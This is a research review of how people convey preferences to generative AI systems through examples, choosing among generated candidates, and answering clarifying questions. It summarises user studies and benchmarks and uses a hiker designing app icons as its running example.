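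One likely reason is that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of facts worth stating. Three colours and three shapes make nine kinds of object and 84 possible sets of three. Six of each make 36 kinds and 7,140 sets, but the colours and shapes to describe only increase from six to 12.

On easy tasks, people taught about as well in words as by demonstration, but the agents did better with demonstrations. I wouldn't read much into that difference, because the agents had to invent a language from very little data, while a person using a language model already has one. The simplest game had only 36 possible assignments of values, and the agents trained on 80% of them. The pairs using language did about as well as the pairs using demonstrations on the assignments they had trained on and fell behind only on new ones.

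The two human studies suggest that a user should consider both how complicated the rule is and whether they can name the features it depends on. If the hiker wants a certain green but has no name for it, an example works well because the software can read the exact colour from the file. Examples help much less when the system lacks the relevant information. One of Wang's participants wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but GPT-4 had no access to the video the comments were about, and labelling more comments as irrelevant wouldn't have supplied that information.

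### Demonstrations made to teach

People give different examples when they know that someone will learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, illustrate why with the concept of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit it, but a learner who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". A good teacher picks examples that rule out other interpretations. Ho and colleagues express this as

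P(teacher shows example *d* | rule *h*) ∝ P(learner infers *h* | *d*)^α

The constant α represents how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful example. Suppose the hiker wants boot prints, whether flat or embossed, and the learner is deciding between "boot prints" and "flat icons". Someone who wanted boot prints and chose at random would show a flat boot half the time. Someone who wanted flat icons might show a flat boot a quarter of the time and would never show an embossed one. If both rules seem equally likely at first, a flat boot makes the learner 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 67% sure of the right rule, while an embossed boot makes the learner certain. The hiker would show the embossed boot 60% of the time when α is 1 and 88% of the time when α is 5.

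Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In one experiment, 58 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous. Half only had to reach the goal, and they took efficient routes. The others knew that another person would learn from their path, and took detours over safe tiles of several colours or looped back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an earlier position 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the first group.

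These detours would be mistakes if people were only trying to reach the goal. But a standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour recovered the true values more accurately from the teaching paths, even though it assumes that people are simply doing the task. So it may help to tell users that a system will learn from what they do. Someone who records an ordinary morning's work for an AI agent to copy will probably leave out the most informative cases.

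Even a well-chosen example can fit several wrong interpretations. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short patterns by making a single necklace of ten beads in two colours. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three patterns, but the first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns and the second fits 46. People tended to make simple necklaces, which usually fit fewer wrong sets. They also tended to lay the patterns out from left to right, as if the learner would read the necklace like a line of text.

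Another 295 people then tried to learn from these necklaces and from ones that computer models had selected. They learned best from the human ones, but on average they still identified only about one of the three patterns from a single necklace. Yet the new necklaces they made were on average less than one bead away from being correct, partly because many necklaces contain the right patterns by chance. Similarly, the hiker's first few menu icons may look right even though the system has learned the wrong style, and the mistake may only appear when she needs an icon for avalanche warnings.

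### What people did when one method wasn't enough

Wang's participants started combining methods on their own. When GPT-4 interpreted a description too broadly, some replaced it with a list of words, hoping the list would catch spelling variants but nothing else. When they couldn't describe a distinction, many pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged, and four included more than five. This sometimes helped, though one participant found that too many similar comments confused the model.

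Wang and colleagues suggest that a system could use a few labels to propose a prompt, which the user could then correct. This would help people who can recognise what they want but can't describe it. Sumers and colleagues recommended a similar order in 2020, demonstrating the general behaviour first and then correcting the details in words. A language model can also invent borderline cases for the user to judge, so the user needn't find them all.

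For the menu icons, the hiker could collect ten varied examples, including some near misses that she dislikes, and give the system seven. The system would then describe the style it inferred, perhaps as "flat white shapes on dark green, with no lettering". She could change "flat" to "flat or embossed" and check whether the revised description correctly classifies the three icons she held back. None of these experiments tested that sequence against a single method. But the written description would let her see a mistaken rule about rounded corners before it affected forty icons, and the held-back examples might reveal a mistake in the wording.

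## What do users gain and lose by choosing among generated candidates?

Collecting ten good examples takes work, and the hiker may not find any existing icon in the style she wants. In a generate-and-select loop, the system makes the examples and she only has to react to them. How well this works depends on how much the candidates differ, when she sees them, and how much time and effort another round takes.

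### How the loop works

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) describes a simple loop in Midjourney's image generator. The user typed a prompt and got four pictures in a grid. A user who liked one could ask for an "upscale", a larger version of that picture. Otherwise, the user changed the prompt and got four more, repeating this until they were satisfied or gave up.

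A system can produce its candidates by running one prompt several times, since chance makes each result a little different, or by varying the prompt. *DeckFlow* (Croisdale, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes three prompts from the user's wishes and makes three pictures from each. One prompt strings the user's words together, one is a language model's tidier version, and one comes from a small model trained to embellish. The user can then feed a picture into the next round and say which part of it matters. For example, the user can attach a landscape to the label "trees" so that the tool borrows only the trees.

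Choosing among computer-generated candidates is older than generative AI. People who made computer graphics in the 1990s had to set many numbers, such as the position and brightness of each light, and couldn't easily predict the resulting picture. *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) calls this "a painful process of manual tweaking" and mentions two existing remedies. In *inverse design*, the user has to state a goal in a form the computer can measure, and the computer searches for settings that meet it. In *interactive evolution*, the user picks the pictures they like, and the computer makes altered copies of those for the next round.

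A design gallery instead generates a wide selection automatically and lets the user browse it. Marks and colleagues identify two technical problems with this. *Dispersion* is finding settings whose results look different, and *arrangement* is laying out the results for easy browsing. Today's generators have made candidates much easier to produce, but both problems remain.

### Several designs before any feedback

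Suppose the hiker will look at five icons in total. She could comment on each one before seeing the next, or look at three before commenting on any. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) tested a similar choice with people who made the designs themselves.

Thirty-three people, mostly students and none of them professional designers, each created a web advertisement for a design magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and then a final version, with the same time for each. They received a critique of every prototype, consisting of three statements that an experimenter picked from a prepared list. The two groups differed only in when they got the critiques. The 17 people in the serial group got each critique right after making the prototype. The 16 in the parallel group made three prototypes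 before getting any critiques, then made two more before getting the rest.

The researchers ran all 33 final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. Magazine editors and advertising professionals also rated them without knowing which group had made each one.

| | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings, first five days | 551 | 326 |
| Clicks per million showings, whole campaign | 445 | 398 |
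| Average time a visitor spent on the magazine's site | 31 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Expert rating, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity among one person's advertisements, on a seven-point scale | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Gain in confidence, on a 20-point scale | 2.5 | 0.4 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the effect on quality looks modest. The parallel group's lead in clicks fell from 69% over the first five days to 12% over the whole campaign, which produced only 501 clicks. Clicks were also an odd measure of quality. One serial advertisement had the fourth-highest click rate, although the experts ranked it 32nd out of 33 and it didn't mention the magazine.

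The data don't support the conclusion that variety made the advertisements better. How varied a person's prototypes were did not predict their advertisements' clicks or expert ratings, and people with some design experience made less varied prototypes but better final advertisements. Dow and colleagues suggest that people learned more by comparing several critiques side by side. Criticism may also feel more personal to someone who has only one design, as eight of the 17 people in the serial group described the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

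They also don't all apply equally to someone using a generator. The hiker doesn't draw the icons, so she has less to learn about drawing and less pride at stake. But one member of the serial group reported having "pretty much stuck with the same idea", and the hiker could easily do the same if she starts correcting the first boot print she sees.

A later experiment, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, also found that parallel prototyping led to more successful designs and wider exploration. Its participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits. If users of generators are equally unaware, they won't think to ask for alternatives, so the system will have to offer them.

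Revision is still needed. The parallel group revised too, and Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, found that people under tight time limits did better when they went through several versions.

### Criticism comes more easily with a comparison

Seeing several designs also changes how people judge them. In *Getting the right design and the design right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006) asked people to test either one interface or three that did the same things in different styles. People rated a design significantly higher, and criticised it less, when they saw it alone than when they saw it alongside the other two.

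One explanation is that people may not want to offend the designer, and it is easier to say that one design is bad when there are three. That should matter less when the designer is software. Another explanation is that people who see only one design have nothing to compare it with, which is just as true of generated work. So a user who approves the only icon on the screen gives weaker evidence of satisfaction than one who picks it over three others.

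Tohidi and colleagues were surprised that even people who saw three designs offered few constructive suggestions for improving them. They described testing as "a means to identify problems, not provide solutions". This limit matters less with a generator than it did in 2006, because the hiker can say that all four icons look too busy and the system can try to work out how to fix them.

### Two tools for designing an app

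Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, compared two ways of organising the loop. They recruited 24 professionals from one software company, half of them designers and half product managers. Each person spent 20 minutes with each of two tools that generate mock-ups of app screens. With one tool they explored ideas for an app that helps office workers manage stress, and with the other an app that helps parents plan weekends. One tool was Stitch, a commercial product from Google. The researchers built the other, MindSpan, to differ from it in three ways:

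| | Stitch | MindSpan |
|---|---|---|
| What the user provides | A free prompt | A form asking for the context, the user, the goal and the tasks |
| What happens next | The tool generates one design | The tool poses design questions with several possible answers, and each combination of answers leads to a different design |
| What the screens look like | Polished | Rough sketches |

Afterwards, participants rated each tool on a scale from one to seven. These are some of the median ratings, with the higher one in bold where the difference was statistically significant:

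| | Stitch | MindSpan |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged comparing alternatives | 3.5 | **5.5** |
| Allowed a wide range of directions | 2.0 | **4.5** |
| Led to ideas they wouldn't have had | 4.0 | **5.5** |
| Gave a good understanding of all the possibilities | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Had a level of polish that suited the stage of work | **5.0** | 3.0 |
| Produced mock-ups they could use to explain ideas | **6.0** | 4.0 |

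The first two results are unsurprising, because MindSpan offers alternatives and Stitch mostly doesn't. The third is more interesting. One product manager said MindSpan had prompted a question that wouldn't have come up with Stitch, about what personality the app's AI should have. Yet people didn't feel they understood the possibilities better with MindSpan, and if anything felt they understood them worse.

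Screen recordings showed that Stitch users stuck with their first design. They adjusted fonts, colours and layouts, but nobody started over with a new prompt to pursue a different idea. One designer said that getting a single finished design "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement". Attachment to the first design may not be the only reason, though. A few people asked Stitch for larger changes, such as a map view, and it either made no change or produced something irrelevant. A tool that handles small changes well but large ones badly will keep people on their first design even if they aren't fond of it.

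Ratings of the two input methods did not differ significantly on any of four questions, but in interviews 19 of the 24 participants found free prompts a more appealing way to start. Filling in the form took an average of 5.9 minutes, about a third of the session, and ten people struggled with it or felt unready, especially for the part about tasks. Others valued what made the form slow. One designer, for example, hadn't separated the app's goals from its tasks until the form required both.

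MindSpan also gave people too much to look at. Participants mentioned facing three questions with four answers each, which makes 64 combinations. The tool summarised each design as a card of bullet points, which some found too busy or too technical. Eleven people said it was hard to preview a design at a glance, because an app has many screens and no single one represents it. The hiker would have less trouble with icons, which take a second or two each to judge.

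Chen and colleagues changed three things at once, so the study can't show which change caused any of these results. The form, rather than the options that followed, may have given people new ideas by making them think about their users. People may have disliked the sketches because MindSpan drew them badly; it was a research prototype, while Stitch was a commercial product. Separating the three factors fully would take eight versions of the same tool. The researchers also asked mainly about exploration, which favours the tool built for exploring, and nobody judged the quality of the final designs.

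Croisdale and colleagues found a similar split between tasks. They had 16 students use DeckFlow, with its nine pictures per round, and a chat tool based on the same image model. The students preferred DeckFlow for open-ended tasks, such as making a picture for their dining room. When they had to copy a given picture as closely as possible, neither tool was a clear favourite. One student said of the copying task that the variety "worked to the detriment" of finding something specific. This fits the mismatch that Ram and colleagues described, in which a system offers options to someone who already knows what they want.

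### Choosing also produces a description

Users of image generators usually rewrite the prompt after looking at the pictures, so a session leaves a written record of what they learned.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied public Midjourney data from early 2023. They used software to sort 169,620 prompts into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one person's attempts at a single picture. In threads of ten or more prompts, the prompts grew steadily longer and their sentences more complex. Prompts that led to an upscale (a request for a larger version of an image) averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for those that didn't.

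In one thread, a user asked for a logo of a walking tiger. The second prompt added a white background, the third had the tiger running, and the last had it jumping with its mouth open, in gold and black. The user had probably wanted the white background all along and forgotten to mention it. The jump looks more like a new idea, or what Wagner and colleagues call a "latent preference".

Users were also learning to write for Midjourney. As threads went on, they used more phrases like "8K" and "highly detailed", which don't describe the scene but are reputed to improve pictures. They repeated words more often, and their prompts became more predictable to a language model. Long first prompts tended to get shorter and short ones longer, until both reached a similar length. Some of that would happen by chance, because an unusually short prompt has more room to grow than to shrink. Still, it suggests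 that people were finding a length that worked well with this generator, not just adding details.

Only 645 threads, or 0.6%, had ten or more prompts, and the average thread had 1.6. The trends therefore describe the small minority of users who kept prompting, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that the effects are small.

People trying an unfamiliar system often don't mean their first prompt as a full request, so a system that treats it as one will often misinterpret what they want. Pyae (2026), in *From Prompts to Worlds*, watched 24 people use Marble, which turns a text prompt into a three-dimensional world that the user can walk around in. Several started with a deliberately broad prompt to see how Marble would respond, then wrote more detailed ones after seeing the results. Over time, their prompts also used more of the vocabulary from the descriptions that Marble generated, with more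 terms for style and lighting.

In DeckFlow, users group pictures they like, and a language model describes what the pictures have in common. One student, trying to copy a picture of some birds, grouped several generated pictures, and the tool correctly identified the birds as zebra finches. The student could recognise the bird but hadn't known its name. Four of the 16 students learned something this way about the picture they were trying to copy.

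So users who choose among candidates often end up with a written specification. If the hiker finishes with "boot print, white on dark green, thick outline, no lettering", she has a good start on her other icons. Phrases she added only to suit one generator may not work in another. The description will also be incomplete, because she had no reason to mention anything that was right in every candidate.

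### Candidates that are nearly the same

Running the same prompt many times doesn't guarantee much variety. Chen and colleagues cite research warning that language models asked repeatedly for ideas tend to return close variations on the same few. They also cite a blind comparison with 92 participants, in which AI-generated prototypes were as usable as human-made ones but less original.

A simple model shows how much near-copies cost the user. Suppose the hiker's liking for the icons that a prompt might produce follows a bell curve. Measure her liking in standard deviations above the average icon, so that an icon at 1 is better than 84% of them and an icon at 2 is better than 98%. If she always picks her favourite, these are the scores she can expect:

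| Icons she sees | Unrelated icons | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.56 |

The near-copies here have a correlation of 0.9, so 90% of the variation in her liking comes from what the icons in a batch share. Picking among 16 of them helps her no more than picking between two unrelated icons. If all 16 are cartoon goats, she can pick the one she likes best, but she won't learn that she would have preferred a boot.

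Designers of these tools therefore have to create variety on purpose. MindSpan has a language model brainstorm 15 ideas, identify how they differ, and offer those differences as choices. DeckFlow gets variety from its three ways of writing prompts. Its embellished prompts gave the most surprising pictures, but several students noticed that these often matched the request less, even though they looked better. A user choosing by general appeal could therefore end up further from what they had asked for.

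The candidates also have to become more alike at the right time. Once the hiker has settled on a boot print, choosing among four boots with different outlines will convey closer to the two-bit maximum for a four-way choice than choosing among a boot, a peak, a compass and a goat. Interactive evolution narrows the range automatically, because each round consists of altered copies of the last pick. But it may narrow around the first acceptable candidate before the user has seen the alternatives.

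### Edits that change more than the user asked for

Late in a session, the user usually wants to fix one detail and keep everything else. Generators that make a whole new result each time are bad at this. A student using Croisdale and colleagues' chat tool had a picture with four birds and asked for six, but the tool produced seven and added a branch.

This problem gets worse as the result improves, because each edit has more good features to disturb. Suppose nine of the icon's ten features are right, and the hiker asks the system to remove the lettering. If the system always removes it but has a 5% chance of disturbing each of the other features, all nine survive with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%, so more than a third of such edits would break something she liked. If only two features had been right, about 10% of edits would have broken at least one of them.

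Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, describe how such changes can add up until a design drifts from what its user first intended. They say this happens partly because users can't see which words in the prompt led to which design decisions. If a request for a "professional dashboard" produces a design in dark colours, the user can't tell whether the word "professional" led to those colours or the choice was arbitrary. They also cite research in which designers often gave up refining after a few attempts and decided it was quicker to start again.

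Their own system explicitly lists design decisions, from the purpose of the product down to individual buttons, and marks how the generated interface reflects each one. In a comparison study, users felt more in control and found it easier to predict the effects of their changes. DeckFlow keeps the parts of a request separate for the same reason, and four students said this made it easier to adjust one part at a time.

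Editing a prompt can also have no visible effect. One person Pyae observed added details to his prompt and got a world that looked the same as before. He then wrote a new prompt from scratch and got exactly what he wanted. Others also gave up on small corrections and rewrote the whole prompt. Stitch users did the opposite. The difference may be that Marble offered no way to adjust part of a world, so a small change took as much work as starting over.

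For the last few details, the hiker may do better to stop generating candidates and edit the image directly. Removing the lettering in an ordinary drawing program takes a few seconds and leaves the boot unchanged.

### When people stop

Users may stop before they find what they want. Midjourney threads averaged only 0.4 prompts that led to an upscale, so at least 60% of threads must have had none. Some of these users may have been happy with the small version or just playing around, but others presumably gave up.

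Pyae's participants often stopped for reasons unrelated to the result, and many still had specific improvements in mind. Marble usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate a world, and sometimes more than 30, and people couldn't always tell whether it was still working. One participant became sleepy while waiting, and another ran out of credits before generating the third world.

Stopping at "good enough" can be sensible when each attempt takes a long time. In the bell curve example, suppose that an improvement of one standard deviation is worth an hour of the hiker's time. She should ask for another icon as long as the expected improvement over her best one so far is worth more than the wait. If each icon takes 12 minutes, she should accept the first one that scores above 0.5, which is better than about 69% of what the generator could give her. If each takes 30 seconds, she should keep going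 until one scores at least 2, which only about one icon in 44 does. Faster generation therefore gives her a better icon even if the generator is no better, provided she keeps going.

However, this rule assumes she knows how good the other icons could be, and someone who has seen only one candidate has almost no idea. She may accept a poor icon because it looks finished, or keep generating long after the system has produced its best one. A varied first batch gives her some idea of what the system can produce, so it can help her decide when to stop even if she picks none of those icons.

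## Do systems do better when they ask the user questions?

In a generate-and-select loop, the hiker has to notice what is wrong with each icon. A system can do some of that work by asking about the details she left out. Questioning combines the other methods. The system chooses what to ask, as in active learning, and she replies in words or picks an option. Her replies add up to a specification without her having to write one from scratch.

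### Questions compared with written prompts

Li and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment in 2023. They had GPT-4 question people by inventing borderline cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended ones. The 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Between 20 and 30 people tried each method on each subject. The comparison groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing articles.

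GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict how that person would judge new cases. If it gave an 80% chance that someone would say yes, it scored 0.8 when they did and 0.2 when they didn't. Li and colleagues also recalculated this score for every minute of the session, to reward methods that produced useful information early.

Questions beat written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons on final accuracy and in 7 of 10 on the speed-adjusted measure. These counts are weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten 38% of the time. Yes-or-no questions did better than the overall count suggests, beating written prompts on all three subjects, although their lead on stealing bread could be chance. For articles, open-ended questions also clearly beat labelling. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and found yes-or-no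 questions and invented cases easier.

On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse when it had people's written paragraphs than when it had no information about those people. The difference may be noise, but some participants did write rules that they later broke, like the one about .com and co.uk addresses. Asking people to judge invented addresses avoids this problem because they never have to state a general rule. It was also the only one of the three kinds of question that clearly made the email predictions better than having no information.

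Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering questions with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were about the same, which is reassuring, but the check would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Five minutes of questions about bread also give people much less to copy than a series of polished pictures would, so the result may not apply to choosing among pictures.

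### Asking with pictures

Wen and colleagues built their tool, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, for people who can recognise what they want but struggle to describe it. Given a short prompt such as the hiker's, a language model lists the features the prompt already settles and proposes others that might matter, such as the main image or the colours. It then writes several complete descriptions that fit the list. If these descriptions differ on a feature, the tool treats that feature as uncertain. It asks the user about the feature with the highest weighted entropy, a measure that combines uncertainty with importance.

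The tool asks by showing a picture for each option. It keeps the rest of the prompt and the generator's random starting point the same, so the pictures differ mainly in the feature being asked about. The user clicks one, the tool adds the answer to the list, and the cycle repeats. Whenever the user asks for a result, a language model turns the list into a prompt that suits the image generator.

In simulations, a language model played the user and answered up to 15 questions about a target picture or brief. The benefit depended on how much the first prompt left unspecified. On professional design tasks, average similarity to the target rose from 0.47 to 0.61. It rose from 0.36 to 0.67 for interior designs, but only from 0.79 to 0.85 for famous landmarks, which the generator could already draw well. Each of these categories contained only a few tasks. On a second set of 30 pictures, which were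 more everyday, similarity rose only from 0.66 to 0.68. When a language model rewrote the prompt without asking questions, the professional average rose only to 0.51, which fits Peng's argument about missing details.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 128 people. Half used the tool and half wrote their own prompts, and everyone had up to 15 minutes to make a picture of their choice, such as a logo or a dream bedroom. People who used the tool gave it an average of 21.8 points out of 28 for how well it matched and supported their intent, compared with 18.2 for manual prompting. They generated an average of 4.9 results, while people who wrote their own prompts generated 8.1. The workload the two groups reported did not differ significantly. One person's 21-word description of a bedroom grew into a 160-word prompt with pastel murals and lights under the bed. Another said, "The question about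 lighting made me realize I cared about that."

The 19.8% comes entirely from users' own ratings, and there was no target to compare the pictures with. Some of the rating questions were about how well the system helped people communicate, so the tool could have scored higher without producing better pictures. The saving in results is also overstated, because it leaves out the pictures that illustrated the questions. People answered about ten questions each, with at least two pictures per question, so they saw more pictures in total than the people who wrote prompts. Those who answered the questions found only 53% of them useful.

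### Training a model to find what is missing

The language model in Wen's tool had no special training in asking questions. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask them, using a method that needs no recorded conversations with people. They start with a detailed description of a photograph and have a language model split it into at least 20 details. They hide between one and 15 of these and have the language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. One request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole but omits the black horse and buggy shown on the sign.

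The assistant sees only the request. It puts its questions to a simulated user, a language model that has the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes a final description, and another model checks which of the hidden details appear in it:

reward = hidden details recovered / details hidden

The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average. If eight details are missing and the average attempt recovers four, an attempt that recovers six has an advantage of 6/8 − 4/8 = 0.25. Details that the assistant could have guessed without asking tend to appear in most attempts, so they add little to this advantage.

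With one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, training made no real difference (14% against 15%), so the improvement came from the questions. An audit found that the simulated user volunteered only 1% of the hidden details in its answers, but 31% of its answers contained two or more details, despite instructions to give one at a time. The assistant had therefore partly learned to ask about broader topics.

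The preregistered study with people had 76 participants and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant wrote a prompt to recreate a photograph, answered up to 15 questions, and stopped whenever they liked. Everyone used both the trained and the untrained assistant, without seeing the final description that the assistant wrote. The averages were:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
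| Time per session | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first prompt, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training nearly doubled the gain, but both gains are small, and nobody asked participants whether they could see the difference. The first prompts were already long, with a median of 74 words, but participants still left out details of a photograph they could look at throughout the session.

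People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, but each exchange was longer, so they read and wrote more in total. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the untrained assistant generated about twice as much text per session, mostly reasoning that participants never saw. The comparison used only one small model, Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show how much this training would improve a leading model.

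### Do models ask when they should?

A model that can ask good questions may still not ask any. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the customer's current account and triggers overdraft fees. In their experiments, four small open models had to work out a person's hidden goals in planning puzzles, and none asked a question unprompted. However, the prompts told the models to name the goals, which did little to encourage questions. When they had models ask questions first, performance improved greatly on some kinds of puzzle.

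*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) is a fairer test because it gave each model a tool for asking the user questions. Across 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when they could already have built on a wrong guess.

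Coding agents also have trouble deciding what to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when deciding on their own. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs for the same request and asks about their differences, much as TiCoder does with tests. It asks many unnecessary questions, presumably because programs can differ in ways that don't matter to the user. *CONTRA* adds a step to filter out those questions. With at most five questions, it had the best F1 score of the methods compared for all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

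How much questions can add is clearest when the request leaves out a lot. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent's instructions told it to clarify the request with a client before starting, and it could ask as many questions as it liked. A language model played the client and answered from the full requirements. The agent then built the software without further help. For two of the models, the researchers also measured how many programs passed every test when the agent couldn't ask anything, and when it had the full requirements from the start:

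| | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column may overstate how badly agents do without questions. The tests require exact commands and formats, some of which an agent could learn only from the client. A human client might accept a program that worked slightly differently. But even after asking questions, both models did much worse than they did with the full requirements. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking.

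Misunderstanding accounts for some of the shortfall. Across the nine models, agents misdescribed 3–6% of the initially missing requirements that the client had fully explained. A task has about five requirements and fails if the program gets any of them wrong. At 5% per requirement, about 23% of tasks would contain at least one such misunderstanding. Much of the rest of the shortfall probably comes from questions the agents never asked.

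Training an assistant to ask good questions doesn't necessarily teach it when to stop. When Pranav M R and colleagues let their trained assistants decide when to stop asking, the assistants usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. They had never had to make that decision in training, where they always kept asking until they reached a fixed limit or the simulated user ran out of patience.

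### Questions that waste the user's time

Asking more is not always the answer, because people get tired of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a measure of this cost that does more than count:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

A language model scores the question on how easy it is to read and answer (*r*, out of 20) and on its expected value (*v*, out of 10). The expected value is high only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up.

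Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. Asking them to confirm which order they mean, when they have only one, might score 18 for readability and 1 for value, giving an effort score of 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2. Asking whether they would accept the same shoes in brown might score 18 and 9, giving an effort score of 1.2. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, people's judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time, excluding ties.

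Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested eight models on customer service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions cut the cost by 36–73%, and they kept 86–94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by a further 13%. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of cost as any other model.

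These results are consistent with those from the Upwork jobs. An exchange of shoes has only a few open details, while a $4,000 program has many, and getting one wrong can ruin the delivery. In Li and colleagues' formula for comparing methods, β, the weight on mistakes, is much higher for the program, so a client should be willing to answer more questions.

A question can also fail because the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore judges a software agent's questions by whether they matter to the task and whether a typical user could answer them. Someone who reports a bug can describe what appeared on the screen but probably doesn't know which function caused the problem.

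### Feeling understood and checking less

Questions also change how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three answers the researchers had prepared in advance. One met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one requirement.

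| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Rating of how well the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Asking questions helped the system match people's preferences, so fewer people requested changes on grounds of taste (11%, against 19% without questions). But acceptance rose by 13 percentage points for faulty answers and 15 for correct ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at telling whether it was correct.

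People were most likely to miss a fault in a part of the answer that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 72% of faulty paragraphs on those subjects, compared with 59% on other subjects. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, and the faulty answer respected their choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Similarly, if a system asks the hiker whether the boot should be solid or an outline, she may check that detail and overlook that the boot is too intricate to make out at fingernail size.

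The study doesn't show whether people relaxed because the assistant had asked or because the answer visibly reflected their choice. Participants also had little at stake, since nobody was going to live in the flat. Someone spending their own money might check more carefully.

Still, the result makes the 19.8% in Wen and colleagues' study harder to interpret, because users of that tool also rated how well a system had understood them after it asked them questions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, such ratings rose even though both groups received the same number of faulty answers. The picture-matching study by Pranav M R and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each result with a photograph, but that measure may not reflect what people care about.

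Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems check their work more carefully wherever it draws on the user's answers, since users check those parts less. A system could also ask the user to compare the result with the original requirements. The researchers haven't tested either remedy.

### Questions that lead, and questions nobody asks

A question with options can influence the answer. If a tool asks the hiker to choose between a mountain, a boot and a backpack, it has assumed that the icon should show an object. As with the invitations in Kim and colleagues' tool Ditto, a preference that first appears in her answer may come partly from the options. In Wen's study, people chose "Other" in only 4.6% of their answers. The options may have covered what they wanted, but clicking a picture is also easier than typing. Wen and colleagues warn that the options may reflect the language model's cultural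 or aesthetic biases, and that users who share those biases won't notice.

An "Other" option also lets the user reject the answers offered but not the subject of the question, so it doesn't prompt the hiker to mention an embroidered look. Wen's tool let people add requirements, and 64 people added 98. The questions had evidently missed some things people cared about, or had not reached them yet.

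Real clients also keep revealing requirements as a job goes on. Li, Wang and colleagues analysed Upwork conversations and looked at requirements that were missing from the initial request but came up later. They found that 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation and 31% after that. An agent that asks all its questions at the start and then works alone would have to get that 31% from a client who may not have thought of them yet.

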